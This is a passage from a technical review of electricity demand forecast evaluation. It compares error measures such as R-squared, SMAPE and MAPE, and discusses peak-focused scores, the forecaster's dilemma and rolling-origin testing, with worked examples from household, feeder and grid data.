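Household demand makes these differences large because it has a long upper tail. Homes use a modest amount of energy most of the time and occasionally a lot more. Neupane found this pattern in the daily readings from Erbil and points out that a model trained to predict the mean will systematically overshoot the median there.

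A simple distribution with this shape is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of demand follows a normal curve. Suppose that a home's demand in a given hour is lognormal with a median of 1 kWh, and that its logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. The home then uses more than 2.7 kWh about 16% of the time, and its mean use is e^0.5 = 1.65 kWh. The lognormal is only a rough model of real homes. In the Erbil data, for example, the logarithm of daily use has two humps, near 11 and 26 kWh.

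The table gives the expected scores of three forecasters who know this distribution exactly. One reports the mean, another the median, and the third the forecast that minimizes expected MAPE, which is e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 kWh.

| Forecast (kWh) | RMSE (kWh) | MAE (kWh) | SMAPE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 | **2.16** | 1.26 | 76.6% | 197% |
| 1.00 | 2.26 | **1.13** | **69.9%** | 113% |
| 0.37 | 2.51 | 1.32 | 94.1% | **68%** |

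The three forecasters differ only in which number they report. The mean has the best RMSE and therefore the best R-squared, which is 0 because the forecast is always the mean. The median has an R-squared of about −0.09, but its SMAPE is almost 7 points lower than the mean's, a gap that many papers would report as a clear improvement.

This matters when forecasts have to add up, because the best MAPE forecasts for the feeders on a substation can add up to a poor MAPE forecast for the substation. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?*, a 2022 commentary, uses an example of two series with the same skewed distribution and a mean of 2 each, which could be the loads of two feeders on one substation. For each feeder, the best forecast is 2 by squared error, 1.678 by absolute error and 0.693 by MAPE. The mean of a total is always the sum of the means, so the best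 substation forecast by squared error is 4. The best MAPE forecasts for the feeders add up to 1.386, but the best MAPE forecast for the substation is 2.674 if the two loads are unrelated and 1.667 if they tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of about 0.78.

### The best forecast by SMAPE

SMAPE's optimum follows from how its terms change as the forecast rises. For positive demand, a forecast above the actual has the term 2(f − y)/(f + y). Its slope, the rate at which it changes as f increases, is

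4y / (f + y)²

When the forecast is below the actual, the slope has the same size and a minus sign. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected SMAPE as long as the possible outcomes above it carry more total weight than those below it, where each outcome's weight is its probability times y/(f + y)². For a smooth distribution with a single hump, the best forecast is the point where the two sides balance:

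total weight of outcomes below f = total weight of outcomes above f

The best forecast is thus a median, but of a distribution reweighted by y/(f + y)². Unlike the 1/y of MAPE, this weight depends on the forecast itself, so in most cases someone has to find the balance by trial. (The last section used the same slope for demand that takes only a few separate values, where a balance point is a peak of the expected score.)

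The weight is greatest when the outcome equals the forecast. It falls to 89% of that maximum when the outcome is half or double the forecast, and to 33% when it is a tenth of the forecast or ten times as much. The weight depends only on the ratio of y to f, and a ratio and its inverse have equal weight. In a lognormal distribution, demand is as likely to be above double the median as below half of it, and the same holds for every other ratio. When the forecast is the median, outcomes above and below it therefore have equal total weight, which is why 1.00 kWh has the lowest expected SMAPE for the home above.

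For other skewed distributions, the forecast that minimizes expected SMAPE lies between the median and the mean. For one of the feeders in the 2022 commentary, it is about 1.74, compared with a median of 1.678 and a mean of 2. For Gneiting's asset, it is about 0.69σ², compared with a median of 0.455σ² and a mean of σ². An engineer who tunes a household model by SMAPE may therefore get forecasts that are too high for a typical day but too low on average.

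If the distribution is symmetric around its mean μ, the mean and median are equal, and SMAPE's optimum lies slightly above both. To see why, take two equally likely outcomes, μ − d and μ + d, and suppose the forecast is μ. Their weights are (μ − d)/(2μ − d)² and (μ + d)/(2μ + d)². Multiplying both by (2μ − d)²(2μ + d)² and subtracting gives

(μ + d)(2μ − d)² − (μ − d)(2μ + d)² = 2d³

This is positive, so the higher outcome always has more weight, and a forecast slightly above μ has a lower expected SMAPE. For a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the forecast that minimizes expected SMAPE is roughly s⁴/(2μ³) above the mean. For a national grid with expected demand of 40 GW and a standard deviation of 1 GW, that is about 8 kilowatts, which is too small to matter. For a home with expected daily use of 10 kWh and a standard deviation of 3 kWh, it is 0.04 kWh. The difference is noticeable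 only when the forecaster knows very little about demand. If the home is equally likely to use any amount from 0 to 20 kWh, the mean is 10 kWh and the forecast that minimizes expected SMAPE is 11.1 kWh.

A fair die also has a symmetric distribution, with an average of 3.5. *Error measures*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting, uses it to show how strongly MAPE favours low forecasts. Forecasting 3.5 gives an expected MAPE of 71%, while forecasting 2 gives only 52%. The best forecast under SMAPE is 4, which is above the average and has an expected score of 46.2%, against 47.1% for 3.5.

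### Models trained on one score and judged on another

Forecasting software usually fits a model by minimising some error on past data, and the choice of error determines which summary of demand the model forecasts. Rostami-Tabar (2026), in *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, says that training a model on one measure and judging it on another is a surprisingly common mistake. A model that minimises squared errors forecasts the mean, so on skewed household demand it may score worse on SMAPE than a cruder model that minimises absolute errors.

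Forecasters can deliberately train a model for a percentage score. de Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues (2016) prove in *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* that finding the best model by MAPE is the same as minimising absolute errors, each weighted by 1/y, where y is the actual value. They mention an electricity consumption contest scored by MAPE, in which contestants had good reason to forecast below the average.

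An error measure that favors low or high forecasts can influence a choice between models without anyone intending it. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* compared ways of combining analysts' financial forecasts into one. Methods that always gave lower estimates than the mean or median generally scored better on percentage errors, while methods that gave higher estimates ranked higher when the error was divided by the forecast instead of the actual value.

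*The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction* (2025), a study of day-ahead electricity prices, uses RMSE as its main score on the grounds that MAE evaluates forecasts of the median, while people in electricity markets usually want forecasts of the mean.

### A recommendation to use R-squared everywhere

Chicco et al. (2021), in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE*, recommend R-squared as the standard score for regression in every scientific field. They exclude MAE, MSE, RMSE and MAPE because these have no upper limit, so a value of 0.7 could be excellent or terrible. They then compare R-squared and SMAPE on invented data and two medical datasets. They rescale SMAPE so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the worst possible score. The table shows the invented cases, with SMAPE converted back to the usual percentages.

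| Actual values | Forecasts | R-squared | SMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Zero for 20 values spread evenly over the range, perfect otherwise | 0.236 | 40% |
| 1 to 100 | Zero for the 10 lowest values, perfect otherwise | 0.995 | 20% |
| 1 to 100 | Zero for 10 values in the middle, perfect otherwise | 0.629 | 20% |
| 1 to 100 | Zero for the 10 highest values, perfect otherwise | −0.096 | 20% |
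| 20 points close to a straight line | The straight line | 0.964 | 22.6% |
| The same 20 points | A curve that passes exactly through the first 10 points and then goes far off | −46 billion | 100% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 1 every time | −0.346 | 23.8% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 2 | 0 | 21.6% |

Chicco et al. argue that R-squared identifies bad forecasts that SMAPE misses. The cases with ten zeros partly support this. A forecast of zero gets the maximum SMAPE term of 200% at any level of demand, so the zeros add the same amount to SMAPE whether they fall on the ten lowest values or the ten highest, a difference that would matter a great deal to a grid operator.

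But the same cases contradict their main explanation, that R-squared is high only if the model predicts most values in every group correctly. The forecaster who gets all ten of the lowest values completely wrong still has an R-squared of 0.995. If those values were a grid's hours of lowest demand, R-squared would barely show that the forecasts for them were useless.

SMAPE looks lenient partly because of the rescaling. Chicco et al. are troubled that the first forecaster in the table still scores 0.80 out of 1. On the usual scale, that is a SMAPE of 40%, about 16 times the Belgian grid operator's average day-ahead error. A SMAPE of 40% is poor for a national grid but could be respectable for a single home, so SMAPE alone does not show whether a forecast is good for its series. R-squared does not show this either, because its baseline is so weak.

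With all 20 points, the straight line beats the curve on both R-squared and SMAPE. The two scores rank them in opposite order only if the test stops at the eleventh point. By then the curve has gone wrong once, which is enough to ruin its R-squared, but its ten perfect points still give it the lower SMAPE. From the twelfth point on, the line is ahead on both scores.

R-squared and SMAPE disagree in the case with seven values because they have different optimal point forecasts. The forecast of 1 every time is the median of the actuals, and no other constant forecast has a lower SMAPE or MAE. Chicco et al. call it a very poor regression, and it does fail to predict when demand rises. But so does the mean of 1.43, the constant forecast with the highest R-squared, which scores 0 on R-squared and 40% on SMAPE. The negative R-squared therefore shows that the forecaster reported the median instead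 of the mean, and a reader can't take it as evidence that R-squared is better at detecting bad models.

### The medical datasets

The first medical dataset has blood tests from 615 people, of whom 540 were healthy and 75 had hepatitis C, some with liver damage. Chicco et al. trained three kinds of model to predict a number that stands for the diagnosis. They trained the models on a random 80% of the people, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions.

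| Model | R-squared | RMSE | MAE | MAPE (fraction) | SMAPE (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.756 | 0.361 | 0.149 | 0.092 | 1.808 |
| Linear regression | 0.535 | 0.498 | 0.283 | 0.197 | 1.840 |
| Decision tree | 0.423 | 0.546 | 0.157 | 0.080 | 0.073 |

The decision tree has a nearly perfect SMAPE, while the other two models score close to 2, the worst possible value. Chicco et al. take this as evidence against SMAPE, but the scores probably result from how the data code healthy people. *HCV data* (Lichtinghagen, Klawonn and Hoffmann, 2020), the public source of the dataset, uses 0 for blood donors, 1 for hepatitis, 2 for fibrosis and 3 for cirrhosis. If the models predicted these codes, any nonzero forecast for a healthy person scored 2, even 0.01.

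The numbers fit this explanation. Healthy people make up 87.8% of the data, so they alone would add 0.878 × 2 = 1.756 to the SMAPE of a model that never predicts exactly 0. The random forest's 1.808 and the linear regression's 1.840 are just above that. Both models would almost never predict exactly 0, because a random forest averages many trees and a regression produces a continuous range of values. A single decision tree can predict exactly 0 for a whole group of healthy people, who then add nothing to its SMAPE. MAPE should be infinite if an actual value is zero, but the published values are finite, so the software must have treated zeros specially for at least that score.

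SMAPE's behaviour at zero caused the problem here, so the result is little evidence of how the two scores compare when demand stays well above zero.

The second dataset covers 2,111 people, and the models predicted a number code for one of seven weight categories, from insufficient weight to severe obesity. The random forest was best by every score. Linear regression came second by SMAPE (0.296, against 0.326 for the decision tree), but the decision tree came second by the other five scores. R-squared has an advantage here because the codes only rank the categories. Adding 1 to every code and every forecast would change the percentage errors but not R-squared. Energy demand, unlike a category code, has a meaningful zero, although net load does not.

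Chicco et al. also note that R-squared, MSE and RMSE rank the models in the same order for the hepatitis data, and suggest that this agreement among three of the six scores makes R-squared the most informative. But as they state earlier in the paper, R-squared always ranks models in the same order as MSE and RMSE, so the three should count as one. Counted that way, R-squared and MAE each give a different order for the hepatitis data, and SMAPE and MAPE share a third. For the obesity data, SMAPE is still contradicted by all the others, but by three scores instead of five. In any case, agreement among most of the scores cannot show which one is right, because each is optimized by a different forecast.

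### How often the scores disagree

In practice, the choice of measure often makes little difference to how forecasting methods rank. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2022) tested this in a large empirical study and found only small discrepancies between rankings, especially when the measures were of the same kind, such as two percentage errors.

That study looked at average ranks, however, and averages can hide disagreements about individual series. Even if the average ranks match closely over many series, the measures may still rank forecasters differently for the one grid a utility has to forecast.

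Disagreement is more likely when forecasters spread their errors differently over time. RMSE divided by MAE equals 1 when every error has the same size, and grows as the error concentrates in a few hours. This ratio is 2.0 for forecaster A and 1.15 for forecaster B. B has the lower RMSE despite its higher MAE when A's ratio exceeds B's by a larger factor than B's MAE exceeds A's. Here A's ratio is 1.73 times B's, and B's MAE is 1.125 times A's, so the order reverses. Readers can do this check for any paper that reports both MAE and RMSE.

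The rankings can also reverse when demand varies widely within the test set. If demand at the peak is three times demand at night, as in the four-hour example, SMAPE gives an error at night about three times the weight of an equal error at the peak. A forecaster that is more accurate at night can then easily rank higher on SMAPE but lower on R-squared than one that is more accurate at the peak. If demand stays close to its average and errors are small, SMAPE is roughly MAE divided by average demand, so the rankings can differ only because R-squared squares the errors.

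Skewed uncertainty can also change the ranking, but its effect depends heavily on how many customers the forecast covers. Suppose a grid's demand tomorrow evening is lognormal with a median of 40 GW, and the logarithm of demand has a standard deviation of 0.03. The best forecast is 40.02 GW by squared error, 40.00 GW by SMAPE and 39.96 GW by MAPE. Few models are accurate enough for those differences to change a ranking. For the single home, where the logarithm of demand had a standard deviation of 1, the corresponding forecasts were 1.65, 1.00 and 0.37 kWh.

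Adding homes together removes most of the skew. If 1,000 such homes used energy independently of each other, their total would have a mean of 1,649 kWh and a median only about 2 kWh lower, so almost the same forecast of the total would score best on both R-squared and SMAPE. But a cold evening raises demand in all real homes, so their energy use is not independent and some skew can remain in the total.

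Finally, opposite rankings are more common among forecasters with similar accuracy, such as the two versions of TimesFM 3.0 at the Delft building. Differences that small could also be due to chance.

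## When do both measures favour the less useful forecast?

R-squared and SMAPE can both give a better score to the forecast that is less useful to an operator. They compare forecast and actual demand separately at each time step, so a peak forecast half an hour early counts as two mistakes, a false peak and a missed one. Forecasters call this the double penalty.

Suppose a home uses 0.4 kWh in each of eight evening half-hours except the fourth, when the oven raises usage to 2.4 kWh. The table shows the scores of three forecasts for that evening.

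| Forecast | Sum of squared errors | R-squared | SMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 kWh throughout, no peak | 4 | −0.14 | 17.9% |
| The full peak, one half-hour early | 8 | −1.29 | 35.7% |
| 0.9 kWh in half-hours three to six, 0.4 kWh otherwise | 3 | 0.14 | 40.2% |

A battery owner would get the most from the forecast with the early peak, because it shows the need to keep about 2 kWh in reserve for that part of the evening. Yet the forecast without any peak does better on both measures, with exactly half the squared error and half the SMAPE.

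The scores behave this way because of the point forecasts that optimise them. If the oven is equally likely to come on in any of half-hours three to six, mean demand in each is 0.4 + 2/4 = 0.9 kWh, so the low hump in the last row has the best expected R-squared. The more likely value, 0.4 kWh, has the lowest expected SMAPE, as it did for the car charger with a standby load. Each forecast is optimal for individual half-hours under its measure, but neither shows how high the evening's peak will be.

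### Letting forecast values move in time

Haben, Ward and colleagues (2014), in *A new error measure for forecasts of household-level, high resolution electrical energy*, proposed an "adjusted error" that lets forecast values move a few steps before the comparison. It works as follows:

1. Choose the largest permitted shift, w, in time steps.
2. For every pair of a forecast value and an actual value, calculate the error that would result from matching them. Give any pair more than w steps apart a prohibitively large error.
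3. Find the one-to-one matching with the smallest total error. A standard algorithm, the Hungarian method, does this efficiently.
4. Report the error that remains after the matching.

With w = 0, this measure is the ordinary error. It uses every forecast value exactly once, so two predicted peaks cannot both be matched to a single real one. Dynamic time warping, a common method for aligning time series, can merge repeated peaks with little or no penalty.

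One test of the idea used an artificial load of 20 time steps with one peak. Its error measure was the fourth root of the sum of the fourth powers of the forecast errors, which weights a missed peak even more heavily than RMSE does.

| Forecast | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, at average use | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Peak at almost the right time | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
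| Peak slightly shifted | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Peak at a completely wrong time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The slightly shifted peak scores barely better than the completely wrong one under the ordinary error, and the flat forecast beats both. If a shift of three steps is allowed, the shifted peak ties with the best forecast. The two still differ in the average distance that values moved, which is 0.6 steps for the shifted peak and zero for the best forecast.

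Haben and colleagues then forecast a week of half-hourly use for three UK households in three ways: a flat forecast, a copy of the same day of the previous week, and an average of past weeks after aligning their peaks. Under the ordinary error, the flat forecast was best for two households and the copy was best for the third. Under an adjusted error, in which values could move by up to an hour and a half, the aligned average was best for all three. Among 600 households, the aligned average beat the flat forecast for 360 under the ordinary error, and for another 208 only under the adjusted error.

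This evidence is limited because the researchers decided beforehand that the aligned average was the best method, and judged the error measure by whether it agreed. They also built that forecast with the same kind of matching that the adjusted error uses, so the adjusted error may favour it. They did not simulate a battery to check which forecast reduced the peak.

The choice of permitted shift, w, is also largely subjective, as they acknowledge. Raising w can only lower the error, and it can change the ranking of the forecasts. For the two less regular households, copying last week beat the flat forecast only when values could move by two hours or more. With shifts of under five hours, values in those two households moved about as far as they would have under random matching, so much of the improvement probably came from chance matches. In the most regular household, values moved much less,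 suggesting the forecast had the real peaks nearly right.

The best shift depends on what the forecast is for. *Permutation-Based Residential Short-term Load Forecasting in the Context of Energy Management Optimization* (2020) simulated energy management in 100 households, using forecasts built from similar past days. Allowing a well-chosen time shift when selecting those days, instead of comparing them hour by hour, cut peak load by over 22.5% on average. It did not significantly reduce costs or increase the share of their own energy that homes used.

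According to the 2014 study, ordinary errors are adequate for smooth, high-voltage demand. Small feeders lie in between. In their later review of low-voltage forecasting, Haben and colleagues expect the double penalty to affect small feeders too, but they found no study that had investigated this.

### What errors in load forecasts cost

The most direct way to test a score is to check whether it tracks the financial cost of forecast errors. In *Assessing and Comparing Short Term Load Forecasting Performance*, Koponen and colleagues (2020) estimated three kinds of cost, mostly with Finnish data.

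For the electricity market, they simulated 200 random sequences of errors over four years for a group of customers and priced the errors at the Nordic balancing price, which a supplier pays or receives for deviations from its plan. The group was only one part of the supplier's portfolio. If the errors of the parts are independent, the total error is

total error = √(e₀² + e₁²)

where e₁ is the typical error for the group and e₀ that for everything else. With e₀ = 3 MW, a group error of 1 MW raises the total by 0.16 MW, and one of 2 MW raises it by 0.61 MW. Cost therefore grows roughly with the square of a small group's error, which Koponen and colleagues take as support for RMSE over MAPE. The same reasoning supports R-squared over SMAPE on a single test set.

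Sequences with the same typical error had very different costs, because most of the cost came from a few hours with extreme balancing prices. Neither R-squared nor SMAPE gives those hours any special weight. The costs were also small, at €0.53 a year per house with a good forecasting model. They would be higher in countries that price surpluses and shortfalls separately.

Forecast errors do the most harm to the network when they underestimate peak demand. The operator then has no time to prevent an overload, and overloaded cables and transformers lose more energy and age faster. Most other errors do almost no harm. Neither R-squared nor SMAPE accounts for this difference, and SMAPE even gives an error at the peak less weight than an error of the same size at night. Koponen and colleagues argue this from the physics of losses and insulation and did not measure costs on a real network.

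They also simulated 500 Finnish customers with 6 kWh batteries, who paid partly for energy and partly for their highest hour of demand each month. To vary accuracy, they multiplied the errors of one real forecast by factors from 0 to 2. Savings fell quickly as errors rose from zero, then levelled off. MAE predicted the savings marginally better than RMSE, and the average error in the 12 monthly peaks predicted them almost as well as MAE over all 8,760 hours. MAPE was available for only a small share of customers. Because every forecast had the same errors at a different scale, the experiment could not show what happens when two forecasters make different kinds of error, which is where the double penalty matters.

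### What errors in price forecasts cost a battery owner

The evidence on electricity prices is more striking, but it concerns a different quantity and decision. Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025), in *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets*, produced 192 sets of forecasts for German day-ahead prices from 2020 to 2024. They simulated trading with two batteries, buying power in the hours forecast to be cheapest and selling it in those forecast to be most expensive. Both batteries held 3 MWh, but one charged in one hour and the other in three.

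The table shows the absolute value of the rank correlation between each measure and profit across the 192 forecasts. A value of 1 would mean that the measure ranked the forecasts exactly by profit.

| Measure | One-hour battery | Three-hour battery |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| MAE | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Correlation of forecast and actual prices within each day | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Price lost by picking the wrong cheapest and dearest hours | 0.96 | 0.90 |

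R-squared would have ranked the forecasts in the same order as RMSE did. A battery owner needs to know only how the hours rank by price and roughly how large the price gap is, so a forecast that is €10 too high all day doesn't reduce the owner's profit. In one illustration, two forecasts with the same RMSE and MAE led to daily profits of €24.68 and €0.16.

The measure in the last row of the table is almost a calculation of profit, so its high correlation with profit is unsurprising. The correlation within each day is stronger evidence that shape matters, although its link with the one-hour battery's profit weakened to 0.26 by the end of the period.

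These results do not carry over directly to demand, because a grid operator whose forecast is 2 GW too low all day has to cover a 2 GW shortfall even if the forecast has a perfect shape. The results do apply in part to someone who uses a demand forecast to decide when to charge and discharge a battery, since the hour of the peak matters there too.

### Magnitude, timing and shape

Some forecasters score the peak separately. The BigDEAL Challenge 2022, a load forecasting competition with 121 contestants, used three peak scores in its final, which covered three US distribution companies. Rubattu, Maroni and Corani (2023), in *Electricity Load and Peak Forecasting*, whose team came sixth, give the definitions:

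- Magnitude is the MAPE between the highest actual and the highest forecast value of each day.
- Timing depends on how many hours separate the forecast and actual peaks. One hour costs 1 point, two to four hours cost 2 points per hour, and five or more cost 10.
- Shape divides each day's demand by its own maximum, does the same for the forecast, and adds up the absolute differences over the five hours around the actual peak.

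Suppose demand is 40, 50, 60, 50 and 40 GW from 4 p.m. to 8 p.m., and the forecast has the same shape one hour early, at 50, 60, 50, 40 and 30 GW. The magnitude error is 0%, the timing error is 1 and the shape error is 5 × 10/60 = 0.83. A flat forecast at 60 GW would have a shape error of 1.00, which is only slightly worse. Magnitude and timing avoid the double penalty, but shape does not, because it compares values hour by hour.

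A timing score can also mislead. In the price study, the number of hours between the forecast and actual price extremes at first correlated well with the one-hour battery's profit, but the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.1 within a year. Solar power had created a second period of low prices around midday, so a forecast that confused it with the night had a large timing error but reduced profit only slightly. Demand with similar morning and evening peaks poses the same problem.

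### Counting overloads on 200 feeders

Kaas, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models*, turned the peak into a yes-or-no question. A fuse melts when the current stays too high for long enough, so they average both the actual and the forecast load over a moving hour and check whether each average exceeds a threshold. At each 15-minute step, there can be a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct all-clear. From these counts they calculate

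precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Low precision means that the operator intervenes unnecessarily, and low recall means that overloads go unnoticed. On an example day with 12 hits, 8 false alarms and 17 misses, precision is 0.60, recall is 0.41 and F1 is 0.49.

The data came from 200 German feeders, which served an average of about 36 homes each, and many had solar panels. The study compared three pretrained models, trained on large collections of other time series but not on these feeders, with five models trained on a year of data from 160 of the feeders. A simple baseline averaged demand on the same weekday over the previous four weeks. Each model forecast four days at a time over a test year starting in April 2024.

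The table shows the baseline, three of the trained models and Chronos-2, the best pretrained model. XGBoost uses decision trees. R-squared is for the median feeder, and precision and recall are for high consumption.

| Model | R-squared | Precision | Recall | F1, high consumption | F1, high feed-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| XGBoost with recent load | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
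| Simple neural network | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| XGBoost without recent load | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Four-week average | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.41 |

Chronos-2 had the best R-squared and the best F1 of all nine models, so either score would have led to the same choice. The choice of score matters lower in the ranking. The neural network's R-squared was more than twice that of the four-week average, but the network missed over half of the high-consumption steps, while the average missed a third. An operator who chose between these two by R-squared would have picked the network, which was worse at warning of high consumption but better at warning of high feed-in from solar panels.

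Weather explains much of the lead on feed-in. Without weather and calendar data, Chronos-2's F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.57 for feed-in, but only from 0.75 to 0.72 for consumption. The weather data were forecasts made one to three hours ahead, which are more accurate than those an operator would have four days ahead. Kaas and colleagues also caution that more sophisticated trained models would probably narrow the gap.

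Real overloads are too rare to count, so an "overload" was any step when the load exceeded 40% of the feeder's highest load. About 16% of all steps on the consumption side exceeded this threshold. F1 also ignores how far a forecast is above or below the threshold. Because it still compares step by step, a peak forecast three hours early produces both false alarms and misses. The moving average reduces this double penalty only for shifts of less than about an hour.

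### The forecaster's dilemma

Calculating an ordinary error over only the hours when demand turned out to be high would be simpler, but it rewards forecasters who exaggerate. Suppose a feeder's evening peak is 80 kW or 120 kW with equal probability, and nothing known beforehand helps to predict which. The best forecast by squared error is 100 kW. If an evaluator scores only the evenings above 110 kW, that forecast misses by 20 kW every time, while a constant forecast of 120 kW has no error. Over all evenings, the 100 kW forecast has an RMSE of 20 kW and the 120 kW forecast has an RMSE of 28 kW.

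*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named the problem and demonstrated it with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and an unpredictable part with variance 2/3. One forecaster knew the predictable part, one always predicted the average of zero, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to the best forecast.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
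|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always predicts the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst overall and the best on the highest outcomes. An outcome is usually extreme partly by bad luck, which no honest forecast includes. If forecasts and demand follow normal distributions and each forecast is the true mean given what the forecaster knows, then among all hours with an actual demand of y,

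average forecast = ȳ + R-squared × (y − ȳ)

When ideal forecasts for a national grid have an R-squared of 0.97, they are on average 0.03 × 12 = 0.36 GW too low when demand is 12 GW above average. When ideal forecasts for a feeder have an R-squared of 0.57, they are on average 0.43 × 20 = 8.6 kW too low when demand is 20 kW above average. The dilemma is therefore mild for national demand and serious for feeders and homes. Larger errors at peaks also don't prove that a model is bad. Chronos-2's MAE on the German feeders was 3.8 kW over all steps and 7.3 kW during high consumption, and part of that increase would occur even with ideal forecasts.

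In *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels*, Chattopadhyay, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026) scored forecasts for Swiss postcode areas and British substations and feeders, both overall and in half-hours when actual demand was high. On 485 feeders, Chronos-2's overall error was 3% higher than that of a seven-day average, but its error in the high-demand half-hours was 31% lower.

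Chattopadhyay and colleagues used a quantile forecast from Chronos-2, a value that demand should stay below with a stated probability, instead of its middle forecast. They chose the quantile partly by its error at high demand, and settled on 70% for feeders and substations. In the substation data used for this choice, moving from 65% to 70% cut the high-demand error by 7.0% but erased a 6.8% lead in overall error over the best model from outside the Chronos family. The competing models had no upward adjustment, so some of Chronos-2's advantage at peaks probably comes from forecasting higher. The researchers limited this exaggeration by requiring a competitive overall error, and they published both scores, so readers can see the trade-off.

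### Peak scores that do not reward exaggeration

Selecting hours by forecast demand as well as actual demand does not solve the problem. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) describes an agency that compares two rainfall forecasters only on days when either predicts at least 20 mm. A forecaster who expects the other to do badly on a given day can predict exactly 20 mm to make that day count.

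An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the hours before anyone knows the demand, for example all winter weekdays from 4 p.m. to 7 p.m. The best forecast for each of those hours is then the same as when every hour is scored. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) recommends checking for bias at high demand by grouping hours by forecast instead of by outcome. If the forecasts in one group average 50 GW, actual demand in those hours should also average about 50 GW.

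The BigDEAL magnitude score avoids the dilemma because it counts every day and penalises peaks that are too high. Its use of MAPE even favours peaks that are slightly too low. The shape score is less safe because it counts only five hours, which depend on when the actual peak occurred. A forecaster who is unsure of the time can therefore gain from predicting too broad a peak.

F1 counts false alarms, so it penalises constant warnings. On the German feeders, a forecaster who predicted high consumption at every step would have a recall of 1 but an F1 of only about 0.27. F1 still gives a milder incentive to over-warn. One more alarm with probability p of being right adds 2p on average to the numerator of the F1 formula and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 whenever p is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.75, another alarm improves the expected score when the probability of an overload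 is above 37.5%.

Taggart gives a score for high values that rewards an honest forecast of the mean. It is the part of the squared error that belongs to values above a threshold a:

- if y and f are both above a, the score is (y − f)²
- if both are below a, it is 0
- if only y is above a, it is (y − a)²
- if only f is above a, it is (f − a)² + 2(a − y)(f − a)

The last line penalises false alarms. For the feeder with peaks of 80 or 120 kW and a threshold of 110 kW, the honest forecast of 100 kW scores 100 on high evenings and 0 on low ones, an average of 50. A forecast of 120 kW scores 0 on high evenings and 700 on low ones, an average of 350. Any forecast below 110 kW also averages 50, even a forecast of zero, so this score has to be used alongside the ordinary squared error. For absolute errors, the equivalent is to raise every actual value and forecast below the threshold to the threshold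 and then calculate MAE as usual.

Emphasising peaks may also be unnecessary for finding the better forecaster. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, tests using scores weighted towards extremes were generally no better at identifying the correct probability forecast than tests using unweighted scores. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) argues in response that weighting does help when a forecaster is good in the region of interest and poor elsewhere. A feeder model that predicts evening peaks well and quiet nights badly would be an example.

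## How much of a difference between two scores is chance?

A test score estimates how accurate a forecaster will be later, and a different test period would have given a different estimate. In *Forecasting time series with constraints*, Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2025) trained a statistical model once and tested it on an unnamed country's electricity demand in two winters. The model's MAE in early 2021, after pandemic lockdowns had changed how the country used energy, was 2.3 times as large as in early 2020.

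Ordinary years differ less, but a mild winter still tends to be easier to forecast than a harsh one. Chance also affects the model, because a neural network starts training from random numbers set by a "seed", and a different seed produces a different network. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* describes four runs of the same automatic search for the best network, which produced four different designs with nearly identical errors on the data used to choose between them. If SMAPE varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, the best of five seeds looks about 0.06 points better than a typical one. Reporting the best of five runs for a new network but a single run for its rival therefore gives the new network a small unearned advantage.

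### Rolling-origin testing

The forecast origin is the last moment whose data the forecaster may use, and a fixed-origin test has only one. For example, a model might learn from data up to 30 November and then predict every hour of December, which gives only one forecast for each number of hours ahead. Hewamalage and colleagues object that averaging the errors of these forecasts mixes very different tasks, and that the result depends on what happened in that one period.

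A rolling-origin test repeats the forecast as an operator would:

1. Train the model on data up to the first origin, such as noon on 31 December.
2. Forecast the next full day, using only information that was available at noon.
3. Move the origin forward by a day, add the newly measured demand, and repeat until the test period ends.

After a year, the forecaster has 365 forecasts for each hour of the day, all made equally far ahead. The training data can grow with each step (an expanding window) or keep a fixed length by dropping the oldest days (a rolling window). A rolling window suits demand that is changing, for example because households are installing heat pumps.

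The researcher also has to decide how often to retrain the model. The price review recommends retraining every day, because companies often do so. Hewamalage and colleagues note that machine-learning models are usually retrained only occasionally and otherwise just receive the new data as inputs. How often a model is retrained can matter as much as the choice of model. Doumèche and colleagues tested two versions of a model on French demand in the winter of 2022–23, when demand was about 10% below its historical trend. The fixed version had an RMSE of 1.95 GW, and the version they updated throughout the winter had an RMSE of 1.14 GW. If a study updates its own model daily but not the models it is compared with, the comparison mostly measures the value of updating.

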